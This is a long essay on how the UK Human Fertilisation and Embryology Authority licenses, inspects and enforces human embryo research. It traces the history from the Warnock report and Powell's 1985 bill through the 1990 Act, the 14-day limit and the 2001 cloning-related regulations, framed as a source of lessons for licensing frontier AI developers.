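# Licensing of human embryo research by the UK Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and its lessons for frontier AI

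## Embryo research and the British decision to license it, 1978–1990

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (the Authority) is the public body that licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos in the United Kingdom. Parliament created it through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (the 1990 Act), and it began licensing in 1991. Anyone who wants to create, keep or use a human embryo for research needs a research licence, which covers a named project at a named place for a limited time. There are also absolute prohibitions on acts that no licence can permit, the best known of which is the 14-day limit. Nobody may keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak (the line of cells that marks the start of the body plan) if that comes sooner.

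Several other countries responded to the same science by banning embryo research outright, leaving no body with the power to permit it. Britain came close to doing so in 1985. Comparing bans with licensing is relevant to whether governments should license frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### The first fortnight of development

Human development starts when a sperm fertilises an egg in the upper part of the fallopian tube, the duct between the ovary and the womb. The resulting cell has a nucleus containing chromosomes from both parents. Outside the nucleus are mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own, inherited from the mother. This separation matters in several later disputes, because laboratory workers can move a nucleus from one egg to another and leave the mitochondria behind.

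The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), known as the Warnock report, led to the 1990 Act and describes the next steps in development. Over four or five days the fertilised egg travels down the tube and divides into two cells, then four, eight and sixteen. At the two-cell stage each cell can still form a whole embryo, and if the two separate they may grow into identical twins. The cells then form a blastocyst, a hollow ball with a clump of cells inside it. The outer layer forms much of the placenta. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics's *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that some of the inner clump goes to the yolk sac and that the remaining cells are pluripotent, meaning they can develop into any part of the future body. Scientists derive embryonic stem cells from this inner clump.

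On about the sixth day, the blastocyst begins to burrow into the lining of the womb. This process, implantation, takes roughly another week, and a large share of embryos never complete it, whether fertilisation happened in the body or in a dish. On the fourteenth or fifteenth day, cells heap up at one end of a flat disc within the embryo and form the primitive streak. The disc, which has a single layer until then, develops three, and each layer forms different organs. Occasionally two streaks form in one disc, and that is the last point at which identical twins can arise. The groove that precedes the spinal cord appears around day 17, and its folds begin to close on day 22 or 23.

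In vitro fertilisation (IVF) moves the first few days of this sequence into the laboratory. It also leaves spare embryos, and the Labour MP Leo Abse explained why in a February 1985 debate, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), the official record of Parliament. Doctors who collected and fertilised a single egg almost never achieved a pregnancy. At one leading National Health Service unit, the last 28 such attempts had produced one. So doctors tried to fertilise six or seven eggs in the hope of having four embryos to transfer, and sometimes every egg fertilised. No careful doctor would discard the extras before the transfer had succeeded. Afterwards the clinic had two or three embryos with no immediate use, which it could freeze, throw away or give to a researcher.

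Nearly all British embryo research has used spare embryos of this kind. A review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found 121 published British studies that used donated embryos and three that used embryos created for research.

### The Warnock Committee

When the first IVF baby was born in July 1978, the question of how to treat an embryo outside the body had never arisen in British law. Abortion statutes gave some protection to an embryo in the womb, but none to one in a dish. In July 1982 ministers appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies and safeguards. Its members included obstetricians, a developmental biologist, a theologian, lawyers and social workers. The government published their report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984).

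Many people who wrote to the committee wanted to know when life begins. Its members declined to answer in those terms because they thought the question seems factual but also involves moral judgement. Instead, they directly considered how people ought to treat a human embryo. They also refused to decide by adding up benefits and harms, arguing that even a perfect calculation would leave open whether the act itself was acceptable. They concluded from the evidence that people of very different beliefs wanted some limits, though they disagreed about where to set them.

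The Warnock report concluded that the human embryo has a "special status", below that of a child or an adult but above that of other laboratory material. The embryo should therefore have some protection in law, which the law could waive for good reason. Nobody should use a human embryo where an animal or some other method would serve, and handling one without a licence should be a crime. The report called for a new statutory body to grant licences, independent of government and of the research institutions and chaired by a lay person. The committee considered this the most urgent of its 64 recommendations. The body would not be able to license keeping an embryo past a fixed time or placing one in the womb of another species, both of which would be crimes.

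They then had to choose the time limit. They conceded that they had no biological basis for choosing one, since each stage of development follows from the last and none matters more than another. Some of the groups that sent them proposals wanted research to stop when implantation starts, near day 6. The Medical Research Council, which funds medical science with public money, preferred the end of implantation, and the British Medical Association proposed 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. A utilitarian argument based the limit on the capacity for pain, which would put it at day 22 or 23, less a few days for safety.

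The committee settled on a limit of 14 days after fertilisation, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen. Most authorities put the appearance of the primitive streak at about day 15, and the committee's members treated the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual, because twinning is no longer possible after it. The limit also suited those who wanted research to stop at the end of implantation. An American federal ethics board had arrived at the same limit in 1979. The committee preferred a count of days to a description of the embryo because a count is precise, and it wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". A laboratory can log the hour of fertilisation and an inspector can check the log without the two having to agree on what the embryo is.

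Seven of the sixteen members published dissents from some part of the research proposals. Four of them, Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross, accepted research on spare embryos but opposed creating embryos for experiments. They thought it inconsistent to grant an embryo special status and then create one with no chance of implantation. The majority replied that an embryo's origin made no moral difference, since neither kind would reach a womb, and that a ban on creation would rule out most study of fertilisation. The other three dissenters opposed all experiments on embryos, so the recommendation to allow the creation of embryos for research had a majority of nine votes to seven.

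Those three, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, wrote the most searching criticism of the plan. They argued that an embryo, unlike a sperm or an egg alone, will become a person if it has the right surroundings, and that it is wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it. They did not claim that an embryo is already a person. They answered the argument that IVF could not improve without experiments by pointing to heart transplants. The early operations all failed, but surgeons undertook each one in the hope that the patient would live, and results still improved.

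They also predicted that doctors would collect more eggs than treatment required, until "spare" became a euphemism, that pressure would grow for embryos made to order, and that the limits on the time and type of research would erode. Some people were already calling for research beyond the fourteenth day. These predictions about how a licensing system behaves over decades can be compared with the later history of the 1990 Act.

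### Powell's bill

The first bill to reach the Commons after the report would have banned embryo research instead of licensing it. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, had won a place in the ballot that allows backbenchers to introduce legislation. He presented his Unborn Children (Protection) Bill on 5 December 1984 with sponsors from several parties (Hansard, 1984). The bill would have made it an offence to create or possess a human embryo outside the body without authority from the Secretary of State, who could give that authority only to enable a named woman to bear a child. Two doctors would have had to apply for the authority, which would have lasted four months, with a possible extension of two. Abse told the House that a doctor in breach would face two years in prison.

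Powell said he had first wanted a bill with a single clause and a nominal penalty. He gave up the idea once he saw that Parliament could not forbid one use of embryos and allow another without some way of checking which was taking place. His bill therefore combined a ban on research with a permit system for IVF. He disagreed with Warnock over who should exercise judgement. He resented the suggestion that Parliament might let a committee, however expert, decide case by case whether to allow something he thought repugnant in itself.

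His speech is among the strongest statements of the case for an outright ban because it conceded so much. He asked members to assume that the research would yield useful knowledge, and to refuse it anyway because the moral and social harm would be too great. He relied on a widespread revulsion at using up, for the sake of knowledge, something whose sole purpose is that it may become a human life. He did not appeal to religion, and said he would make the same plea to an assembly of atheists. He also did not define when a human being begins, a question he thought probably impossible to settle. There was evidence that many people shared the revulsion he described, as supporters of a ban claimed to have gathered two million signatures on petitions against embryo research in under two months.

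The bill's opponents argued mainly about its consequences. Abse said that it would end IVF in Britain, since any doctor with embryos left over after a transfer would immediately be breaking the law by possessing them. He quoted the fertility specialist Robert Winston, who thought a four-month permit absurd when his patients took 14 months on average to get from first assessment to pregnancy. The Medical Research Council had warned that good clinics would close if the law stopped them from improving a poor success rate. Dafydd Wigley, a Welsh nationalist who had lost a son to illness six weeks earlier, spoke up for children with inherited disease. Jo Richardson, for Labour, cited the National Federation of Women's Institutes, whose members had almost unanimously found embryo research repellent but had reluctantly accepted it under licence up to the fourteenth day.

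Several supporters of the bill denied that the research could help such children. One of them, citing the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, told the House that a 14-day embryo has no muscles or lungs, so nobody could learn about muscular dystrophy or cystic fibrosis from it. But the faulty gene in an inherited disease is present in every cell from fertilisation, so a test for it needs only one cell. The Warnock report had already described such a test, though the committee thought it was a long way off.

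At half past two on 15 February 1985 the House voted by 233 to 56 to end the debate, and then by 238 to 66 to give the bill a second reading, which approved it in principle. Norman Fowler and Kenneth Clarke, the ministers responsible for health, voted against it. Fewer than half of the 650 members voted. *The Spectator* wrote in its *Notes* (1985) that the vote had "probably destroyed" the chance of a comprehensive bill on Warnock's lines.

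Norman St John-Stevas, who supported the bill, had warned in the debate that such bills fail at the report stage, when the whole House considers amendments and opponents can use up the few Fridays available. Only government time could save this one. *Save Life and the Bill*, a leading article in The Spectator in May 1985, observed that most of the Cabinet had abstained in February and that the government was too divided to provide that time.

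The bill's last opportunity came on Friday 7 June. Andrew Bowden, a Conservative, had won first place in a different ballot and used it to propose a motion letting the House sit for as long as the bill's remaining stages required. The Speaker told members that other business would come first (Hansard, 1985). Dennis Skinner, a Labour member who had voted against the bill in February, moved the writ for a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, a formality that takes precedence and usually passes in seconds. The debate on the writ included two divisions and runs to some 25,000 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985). Petitions followed, including two from patients of the Bourn Hall IVF clinic, with 22 and 29 signatures (Hansard, 1985). Bowden rose at 2.15 pm, 15 minutes before the end of business (Hansard, 1985). The motion ran out of time, and the bill failed.

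So Britain avoided a ban because of the rules of the House and the persistence of a few members. Nothing in the vote suggests that licensing was the natural British choice. Opinion in the Commons did not shift quickly afterwards. A motion of December 1988 still cited the "substantial and sustained majorities" that Powell's measure had won in successive sessions (Hansard, 1988).

### Voluntary licensing and the votes of 1990

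After the bill failed, no law governed embryo research. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority of scientists, doctors and lay members. It wrote guidelines that broadly followed Warnock's recommendations, visited centres, approved or refused their projects and held them to the 14-day limit. It had no legal powers, but a centre that defied it risked its reputation and perhaps its public grants. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, expecting that a statute would replace it.

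The College had told Warnock that it favoured 17 days, and it now helped to enforce 14. This was a small concession, because nobody could yet keep an embryo alive for even half that time. Still, by the end of the decade members of Parliament could examine a licensing system that had operated for several years, whereas in 1985 they had only a proposal.

Scientists, doctors and patients also organised. Members of Progress, a campaign group formed in 1985 in response to Powell's bill, explained the research to politicians in person. The group also put forward infertile couples and families with inherited disease, which gave it the advantage of identifiable people who stood to gain from the research. The campaigners could not match their opponents' two million signatures. Hansard (1985) records one petition from May 1985, headed "No to Powell", with 337.

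Both sides also fought over names. The title of Powell's bill referred to unborn children, which one opponent told the Commons was misleading. The Voluntary Licensing Authority adopted the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days. The developmental biologist Anne McLaren, who had sat on Warnock's committee, defended the term on scientific grounds. Most cells of the early embryo go to the placenta and membranes, and an observer can identify the cells that will form the body only once the primitive streak appears. On that view, "embryo" had been used for two different things. Critics replied that embryologists had managed with one word until the research needed defending, and that the new one removed a moral objection by definition. The 1990 Act followed the critics in using "embryo" from fertilisation onwards, and it reflects the biological point only in its choice of the streak as a limit.

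The dispute rested partly on whether an early embryo is an individual. Supporters of research said that while an embryo can still become two, it is hard to identify it with any particular future person, and so hard to say whom its destruction wrongs. Opponents answered that something that may later divide can still be one thing now. *A Briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) Consultation* (2023), from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, presents a strong form of the opponents' position. It argues that each of us was once an embryo, and that anyone who had killed that embryo would have taken the whole of our later life. On this view, our ignorance of the loss would no more excuse the killing than it would excuse the painless killing of a newborn. It concludes that research that destroys embryos is lethal experimentation on human subjects who cannot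 consent, and that no benefit or licence can make it right.

The same briefing criticises the idea of special status from this side, as respect in words for something that the law allows scientists to destroy. The criticism has force because Warnock's committee never said how much benefit would outweigh the embryo's claim. Defenders can reply that moral standing may come in degrees. A second Nuffield Council on Bioethics briefing, also entitled *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), describes gradualist views, on which an embryo's claims grow as it develops, and views that value embryos for what they symbolise to others. Someone who holds either kind of view can think that embryos deserve some protection, but not as much as a child. Neither side has refuted the other. A licensing law can operate without their agreement, but those who hold the Anscombe view must then live under a statute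 that permits what they regard as homicide.

The government finally introduced its own bill late in 1989, with two versions of the main clause, one prohibiting research and the other permitting it under licence. Members had a free vote. In April 1990, a few days before the Commons decided, Alan Handyside, Robert Winston and colleagues in London reported pregnancies in women at risk of passing on diseases that affect boys. They had taken a single cell from each embryo, tested it to determine the embryo's sex, and transferred only female embryos. Warnock's committee had thought this technique distant, and its use countered the claim that research on such early embryos could do nothing about inherited disease.

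Both Houses voted for licensing, the Lords on 8 February and the Commons on 23 April. The votes are usually given as 234 to 80 in the Lords and 364 to 193 in the Commons.

| Commons vote | For permitting research | For prohibiting it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1985 (Powell's bill, second reading) | 66 | 238 |
| 23 April 1990 (choice of clauses) | 364 | 193 |

Between the two divisions, votes for prohibition fell by about a fifth and votes for permitting research rose more than fivefold. Members changing sides cannot account for most of that, since some 250 more members voted in 1990 than in 1985, and a general election had intervened. Many who had stayed away from a backbencher's bill on a Friday turned up for a government one, and they voted heavily for licensing. Nobody can now separate how far the new genetic test, the campaign and the record of the voluntary body each moved them, since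 all three reached them together. The delay mattered in any case, because if Bowden's motion had passed in June 1985, the Commons would probably have sent the ban to the Lords before any of the three existed.

### What counts as durable restraint

When Parliament adopted the 14-day limit, embryologists could keep a human embryo alive for five or six days, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes. Reports of embryos that came near day 14 did not appear until 2016, so for a quarter of a century every laboratory in Britain could comply without trying. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021), a chapter in a volume on medical law, calls the regulatory model "remarkably resilient". That is a fair judgement of the institution, but the model's resilience does not show that it restrained anyone, because a limit that nobody can reach will survive under almost any system.

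A limit shows durable restraint only if it stayed in law, people obeyed it, and those people had become able to cross it and wanted to. If Parliament lifts a limit as soon as it starts to bind, the limit has failed, however orderly the amendment. Inspection and records matter because someone other than the researcher has to be able to see that the limit was obeyed. If no scientist thinks an experiment is worth doing, obedience to a rule against it is not evidence of restraint. A project that the Authority licenses within the 1990 Act breaks no limit, but a long run of such licences may still bear out the three dissenters' forecast if each one makes the next limit harder to defend. The first serious test of the limits came with cloned embryos, about a decade after the votes.

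## How a research licence is granted, inspected and enforced

The 1990 Act bans some acts outright. It also makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo without a licence. Other research, such as experiments on eggs or sperm alone, needs no licence.

### Three classes of act

The Act covers live human embryos outside the body. An egg counts as an embryo as soon as it begins fertilisation or any other process that can produce an embryo.

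Section 3 contains most of the absolute prohibitions, including the 14-day limit. The law treats the primitive streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day at the latest, counting from the day the process of creating the embryo began and excluding any time in the freezer. A scientist therefore cannot keep a slow-growing embryo into a fifteenth day, even if it has no streak yet. The section also prohibits placing a human embryo in an animal. Ministers can add to these prohibitions through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve, but removing one would take a new Act.

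The law also prohibits placing any embryo in a woman except a permitted embryo. Section 3ZA defines this as an embryo made by fertilising an egg from a woman's ovaries with sperm from a man's testes. The nuclear and mitochondrial DNA of the egg, the sperm and every cell of the embryo must be unaltered, and the embryo may contain only cells produced by the division of its own cells. This definition excludes embryos with edited genes, embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, and cloned embryos, which are made without sperm. Regulations can make an exception only for techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Because the rule applies to transfer to the womb, the Authority can license research on altered embryos without allowing anyone to start a pregnancy with them.

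Section 4A extends the licence requirement to human admixed embryos, which combine human and animal material. Scientists may make them for research, subject to the same 14-day limit, but nobody may place one in a woman or an animal.

According to the HFEA's guide *Applying for a research licence*, scientists can study eggs or sperm without a licence, but need one as soon as they try to fertilise an egg. They do not need a research licence to work on stem cells already derived from an embryo, because the cells are not themselves an embryo.

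Section 41 sets the maximum prison terms.

| Act | Can the Authority license it? | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| Placing in a woman an embryo that is not a permitted embryo | No | 10 years |
| Keeping or using an embryo past the 14-day limit | No | 10 years |
| Placing a human embryo in an animal | No | 10 years |
| Creating, keeping or using a human admixed embryo | Yes, for research | 10 years without a licence |
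| Creating, keeping or using a human embryo | Yes | 2 years without a licence |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information to obtain a licence | Not applicable | 2 years |
| Research on eggs or sperm alone | No licence needed | None |

Someone who creates an ordinary embryo without a licence faces up to two years in prison, and someone who creates a human admixed embryo without one faces up to ten, although the Authority can license either. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so a campaign group cannot prosecute a researcher without it. Licence holders and their staff have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence. Breaking a licence condition is not generally a crime in itself, but it can give the Authority grounds to revoke the licence.

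### Purpose and necessity

Schedule 2 to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* (1990) contains two tests that every research project must pass. The purpose test is that the activity must appear to the Authority to be "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight purposes:

- increasing knowledge about serious disease or other serious medical conditions
- developing treatments for them
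- increasing knowledge about the causes of other congenital conditions
- advancing the treatment of infertility
- increasing knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
- developing better contraception
- developing ways to detect genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
- increasing knowledge about how embryos develop.

A project can also qualify if it would yield basic knowledge that may later help with serious disease. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* originally listed five purposes, all related to reproduction or congenital disease. Parliament later added serious disease in general and the development of embryos.

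The purpose test excludes few projects, because "desirable" is a weak requirement and almost any competent experiment on an embryo will add to knowledge of how embryos develop. A company's plan to test cosmetics on embryos would presumably fail, but it is hard to think of a university laboratory's project that would be refused on this ground.

The necessity test is stricter. The Authority may not grant a licence unless it is satisfied that the proposed use of embryos is necessary for the research. This puts one of the Warnock committee's recommendations into law. A project on a grave disease can pass the purpose test and still fail the necessity test if researchers could answer the question just as well with mouse embryos or existing stem cells.

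However, the researcher chooses the question, and finding out how a human embryo does something nearly always requires human embryos. The test can therefore reduce the number of embryos used and stop scientists from using them for convenience, but it does not assess whether the question is worth answering. Neither test sets a minimum expected benefit, so Parliament, like the Warnock committee, left open how large the benefit must be. The Authority has some discretion, since section 16 provides that it "may" grant a licence when an application meets the requirements, but it must give reasons if it refuses.

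### From enquiry to decision

A researcher first submits an enquiry form and usually talks to the Authority's staff, who advise on how to meet the Licence Committee's requirements. The researcher then needs approval from an independent research ethics committee before applying. The steps are the same for contentious applications, such as the Crick Institute's application to edit the genes of embryos.

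The applicant must also name a single "person responsible", who supervises the work and answers for it in law. That person must complete an assessment of their knowledge of the legislation and satisfy the Authority about their character and qualifications. Under section 17, they must ensure that staff are suitable, equipment and practices are proper, and everyone follows the licence conditions. If something goes wrong, the Authority already knows whom to hold to account, which would be harder if the only licence holder were a large university.

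The application fee is £500 to £750, depending on the project. Linda Nordling reported in The Scientist (*UK scraps embryo fee hike*) that the Authority had once proposed raising the fee from £200 to £6,000, but dropped the idea after stem cell scientists warned that it would stifle research.

Once HFEA has received the fee and the complete application, peer reviewers check whether the project meets the statutory requirements, needs human embryos, and needs the number and types of embryo proposed. If their reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through the protocols. The Licence Committee then decides based on the application, the reviews and the inspection report. It considers applications every other month, and HFEA aims to process most of them within four months of receiving all the information it needs.

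The 1990 Act allows the Authority to delegate decisions to committees, individual members or staff. The Executive Licensing Panel, which consists of staff, handles some research licence renewals instead of the Licence Committee. The HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics* shows that on 7 July 2026 the panel renewed the research licence of the Centre for Reproductive Medicine in Coventry for three years.

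A research licence can last at most three years, compared with five for a treatment licence. This limit allows the Authority to stop a project even when there has been no misconduct. To revoke a licence early, it has to establish one of the grounds in section 18, such as false information in the application or a failure by the person responsible. At renewal, the researcher has to satisfy the Authority again that the work is necessary, and if other methods have since made embryos unnecessary, the project should end.

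An applicant can challenge a proposed refusal in three stages. The Authority must first give notice of the proposed refusal and its reasons, and the applicant then has 28 days to ask to make representations in writing or in person. If the Authority confirms the refusal, the applicant has another 28 days to require reconsideration by an appeals committee, which makes a fresh decision and can include people from outside the Authority. The applicant can then appeal on a point of law to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. A researcher can challenge the variation or revocation of a licence in the same way.

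Only applicants, licence holders and those responsible for the work have these rights. Someone who thinks the Authority should have refused a licence would have to ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. The Authority may therefore have to defend a refusal, but never a grant, before an appeals committee that looks at the whole case again, and this could make it more willing to grant licences.

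### Lay and professional members

The Authority's composition is meant to counter any such tendency. The Secretary of State appoints all the members for renewable terms of up to three years. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, or people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body or helped to commission or fund research on them. People from these groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. The board now has 14 members, so if the chair and deputy are among them, four or five of the remaining 12 must come from these groups. Scientists and doctors can explain the work to the other members but cannot outvote them at a full meeting.

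A member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally cannot take part in the decision. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no effect. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the full board usually meets at least six times a year, and its ordinary meetings are public, though they may begin with a private session.

A lay member is someone without these professional connections, such as a lawyer, a philosopher or a retired teacher. The Act reserves no seats for people who object to embryo research. Lay control can stop the research professions from regulating themselves, but it does not guarantee that anyone on the board would have voted for a ban in 1990.

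### Donors, records and inspectors

Every embryo research licence requires donors' written consent. HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) require researchers to tell donors what the project is, how it is funded and what the researchers stand to gain. They must also tell donors that their decision will not affect their treatment, and that they can change or withdraw their consent until the team uses the embryo. If the team plans to derive stem cells, it must tell donors that the cells may survive indefinitely, go to other laboratories and be used commercially, and that the donors will receive nothing from any commercial use.

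Several of the conditions relate to the three Warnock dissenters' worry that doctors would collect more eggs than treatment required. A centre must keep clinical and research roles separate. Someone not directly involved in the patient's treatment must be available to discuss the donation with the patient, and nobody may pay for eggs, sperm or embryos unless the Authority has authorised it. These rules weaken a doctor's incentive to produce spare embryos, but an inspector would still struggle to prove why a doctor had collected ten eggs rather than eight.

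Consent covers a particular project, and researchers may not use the embryo for anything else. This gives donors control but wastes embryos, because a patient who wants to give spare ones to science must find a project that is recruiting at the right time, and many clinics have no link with one. British laboratories use fewer embryos than they did in the early 2000s, and the difficulty of matching donors to projects is one plausible reason. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) proposed changing the law so that patients could consent to their embryos going into a research bank. However, a patient may be glad to help a study of miscarriage but unwilling to help one on genome editing, and a general consent would leave that choice to others unless the bank recorded such limits.

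Inspectors may enter the premises at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and watch the work. The centre must label each embryo uniquely and follow written procedures to ensure that none develops past the 14-day limit. The HFEA reminded research centres in a bulletin that they must also report each year how many embryos they have created, used or disposed of.

These records make cheating harder because most embryos used in research come from fertility clinics, which are also licensed and keep their own records. An inspector who doubts a laboratory's figures can compare them with the clinic's. A laboratory that wanted to grow an embryo in secret for 16 days would have to explain why one was recorded as arriving but not as leaving, or persuade a clinic to risk its business by supplying one without recording it. The laboratory could still falsify the date it destroyed an embryo.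 An inspector who visits only occasionally would be unlikely to catch that unless a member of staff reported it, and the person responsible would be among those with a reason to keep quiet.

### The record on enforcement

The activity table in HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) counts 136 active clinics and research establishments together. Staff carried out 92 inspections in the year and put three new licence applications and 50 renewals before the licensing committees. The table does not separate research from treatment or list refusals, so it does not show how many research licences are in force or how often the Authority turns a project down.

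A low number of refusals could mean either that early screening works or that the Authority approves whatever competent scientists propose. Applicants talk to the Authority's staff and persuade an ethics committee before the Authority decides, so weak projects should drop out or change before then. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how many enquiries never became applications and how much reviewers changed the projects that went ahead.

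The Authority's money also comes mainly from treatment. It had an operating income of £6.8 million in 2025–26 and 88 staff at the end of that year. About 85% of its funding came from licence and treatment fees and bank interest, and 15% came from a government grant. Its operating income was equivalent to £50,000 for each active centre, while the application fee for a research project, which may last three years, is at most £750. In effect, IVF patients and the health service subsidise the supervision of embryo research.

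This arrangement gives the Authority almost no financial reason to keep research projects going, as it would have if it depended on research fees. But its budget depends on how many people have fertility treatment. When IVF activity fell short of forecasts in the second half of 2025–26, the Authority went into deficit and delayed recruitment and some spending. It is now reviewing its fees. Ministers, who supply the grant and appoint the members, have also at times proposed abolishing the Authority.

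The best-known enforcement cases concern clinics. In January 2007 the Authority obtained warrants to search two London clinics run by the fertility doctor Mohamed Taranissi. The High Court quashed the warrants later that year because the Authority had obtained them unlawfully. The case showed that a licence holder with enough money and determination can defeat the regulator in court when its officials fail to follow proper procedure. A research institute could do the same, although the case was about treatment and is not evidence of how the Authority polices laboratories.

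In March 2024 the Authority suspended the licence of the Homerton Fertility Centre in east London after freezing errors led to the loss of patients' embryos. A suspension takes effect immediately, lasts for up to three months and is renewable. The Homerton case, which again involved failings in treatment rather than research, is evidence that the Authority will suspend a health service clinic's licence even though doing so disrupts patients' treatment.

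### The gap between a warning and revocation

Suspending a licence is a severe step, and the Authority says it has too few milder ones. Its staff can make recommendations or call the person responsible to a meeting, but its formal powers are to revoke a licence, suspend it or change its conditions. In its 2023 proposals, the Authority criticised the law for requiring it to show grounds for revoking a licence, or at least to suspect that they exist, before it can use the lesser sanctions. As a result, a clinic that falls short, but not badly enough to be closed, may carry on for longer than it should.

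This matches the Act on suspension, since section 19C requires reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a case for revocation. The Act is less clear on conditions. Section 18A(3) allows the Authority to vary a licence that it has the power to revoke, but subsection (5) separately allows it to add, remove or change a condition without an application, and does not mention revocation. On its face, that is a milder power of the kind that the Authority says it lacks. It would still be slow to use, because a clinic can contest a new condition through representations and then reconsideration, and the condition has no effect until that process ends, which can take many months.

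*Regulatory reform*, an HFEA discussion paper from March 2022, proposed a "ladder of escalation". The Authority would be able to impose conditions, suspend all or part of a clinic's service for a fixed period, or fine the clinic, without first having grounds to revoke its licence. Revocation would remain for the worst cases. The 2023 proposals kept graded sanctions and fines, with the fines going to the Treasury. They also suggested a simpler appeal, in which a clinic would go straight to the appeals committee or to a tribunal.

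Some respondents to the Authority's consultation feared that rich clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business, or pass them on to patients. The Authority answered that fines improve compliance in other sectors and that it would keep the powers it needs to act quickly. A fine smaller than what a clinic earns from a breach would not deter it, and neither document proposed an amount.

The case for graded sanctions is based mainly on clinics. The 2022 paper left research licensing for separate consideration, and the 2023 argument is mostly about protecting patients. The Authority wants milder sanctions because closing a clinic harms people in the middle of treatment. Suspending a research licence mainly harms the scientists, along with any donors whose embryos go to waste. The Authority should therefore find it easier to suspend a laboratory than a clinic, so the lack of intermediate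 sanctions matters less for research. Intermediate sanctions would still help with persistent small failings, such as poor records, for which stopping a whole project would seem excessive.

Inspectors can also harm research. Lord Winston, the fertility specialist who had helped to develop embryo testing in 1990, described his experience of inspections in a House of Lords debate on fertility law on 4 June 2026. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, he said that his laboratory had received a "fantastic review" one year and a "terrible review" the next, and that he could see no reason except that different people had carried out the inspection. He said that some inspectors were in private practice and jealous. His closest colleague was so discouraged by the bad review that he gave up embryo research.

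This criticism concerns research, unlike most of the enforcement record. It is one scientist's account of his own laboratory, and he had an obvious interest in the result. A laboratory can also get worse in a year. But his complaint points to a weakness in a system that relies on words such as "suitable" and "proper", which two competent inspectors may apply differently. The Authority's code of practice gives inspectors some common guidance, and an applicant who loses a licence because of a bad report can appeal. The colleague who gave up had not lost a licence, so an appeal would not have helped him.

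Baroness Deech, a former chair of the Authority, opened the debate and asked for a select committee and a draft bill. Baroness Blake of Leeds replied for the government that it had no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament but was considering options for later. For now the Authority has to work with its existing sanctions.

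## Cloned embryos and animal-human embryos, 2000–2009

The drafters of the 1990 Act assumed that a human embryo begins when a human sperm fertilises a human egg. In the 2000s British scientists asked for permission to make embryos without sperm, by cloning, and then to make them with cow eggs. Each time, the Authority had to decide whether the result was legally an embryo before it could consider whether the research was necessary.

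### Cell nuclear replacement

Cell nuclear replacement is a way of cloning an embryo from an egg and an ordinary body cell. Embryologists first remove the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg with a fine glass needle. They place a body cell, such as a skin cell, against the egg and fuse the two with a pulse of electricity. A chemical signal then starts the egg dividing, as a sperm normally would. In the few cases where this works, the egg resets the adult nucleus to an embryonic state. After five or six days, the embryo becomes a blastocyst with the same nuclear DNA as the person who gave the body cell.

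Pattinson and Kind (2017) point out in *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning and statutory* that the whole body cell, not just its nucleus, usually goes into the egg during cloning. The clone therefore has mitochondria from both cells and could inherit a mitochondrial fault from either. Most accounts describe only the nucleus as going in, and the judges in the cloning case understood it that way.

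Scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh used this method to make Dolly the sheep, and announced her birth in February 1997. She was the only lamb from 277 fused eggs. In principle, a doctor could place a cloned human embryo in a womb to produce a child, which is called reproductive cloning. Researchers mostly wanted cloned embryos for their stem cells. A patient's body might accept a transplant of cells from an embryo cloned from the patient, and a laboratory could use cells cloned from someone with a nerve disease to watch the disease develop.

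The Authority soon declared that using the technique on human cells would need a licence, and that it would not issue one for treatment. The government's barrister advised in 1997 that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. Britain therefore had a working ban on reproductive cloning before Parliament voted on it. But the ban was only the Authority's policy of refusing licences, and would fail if the Authority turned out to have no power over cloned embryos.

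### The regulations of 2001

Scientists who wanted stem cells faced a separate obstacle, because the original Act's five research purposes did not cover a project on Parkinson's disease, whatever kind of embryo it used. In August 2000 an expert group under the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended extending the list of purposes. The Commons approved new regulations on 19 December 2000 and the Lords on 22 January 2001, according to DRZE's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, a summary by a German reference centre for bioethics.

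The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added three purposes for which the Authority could license embryo research: increasing knowledge about embryo development, increasing knowledge about serious disease, and using that knowledge to develop treatments. Ministers made the regulations under the 1990 Act, so Parliament did not need to pass a new one. Members of Parliament could accept or reject the regulations but not amend them.

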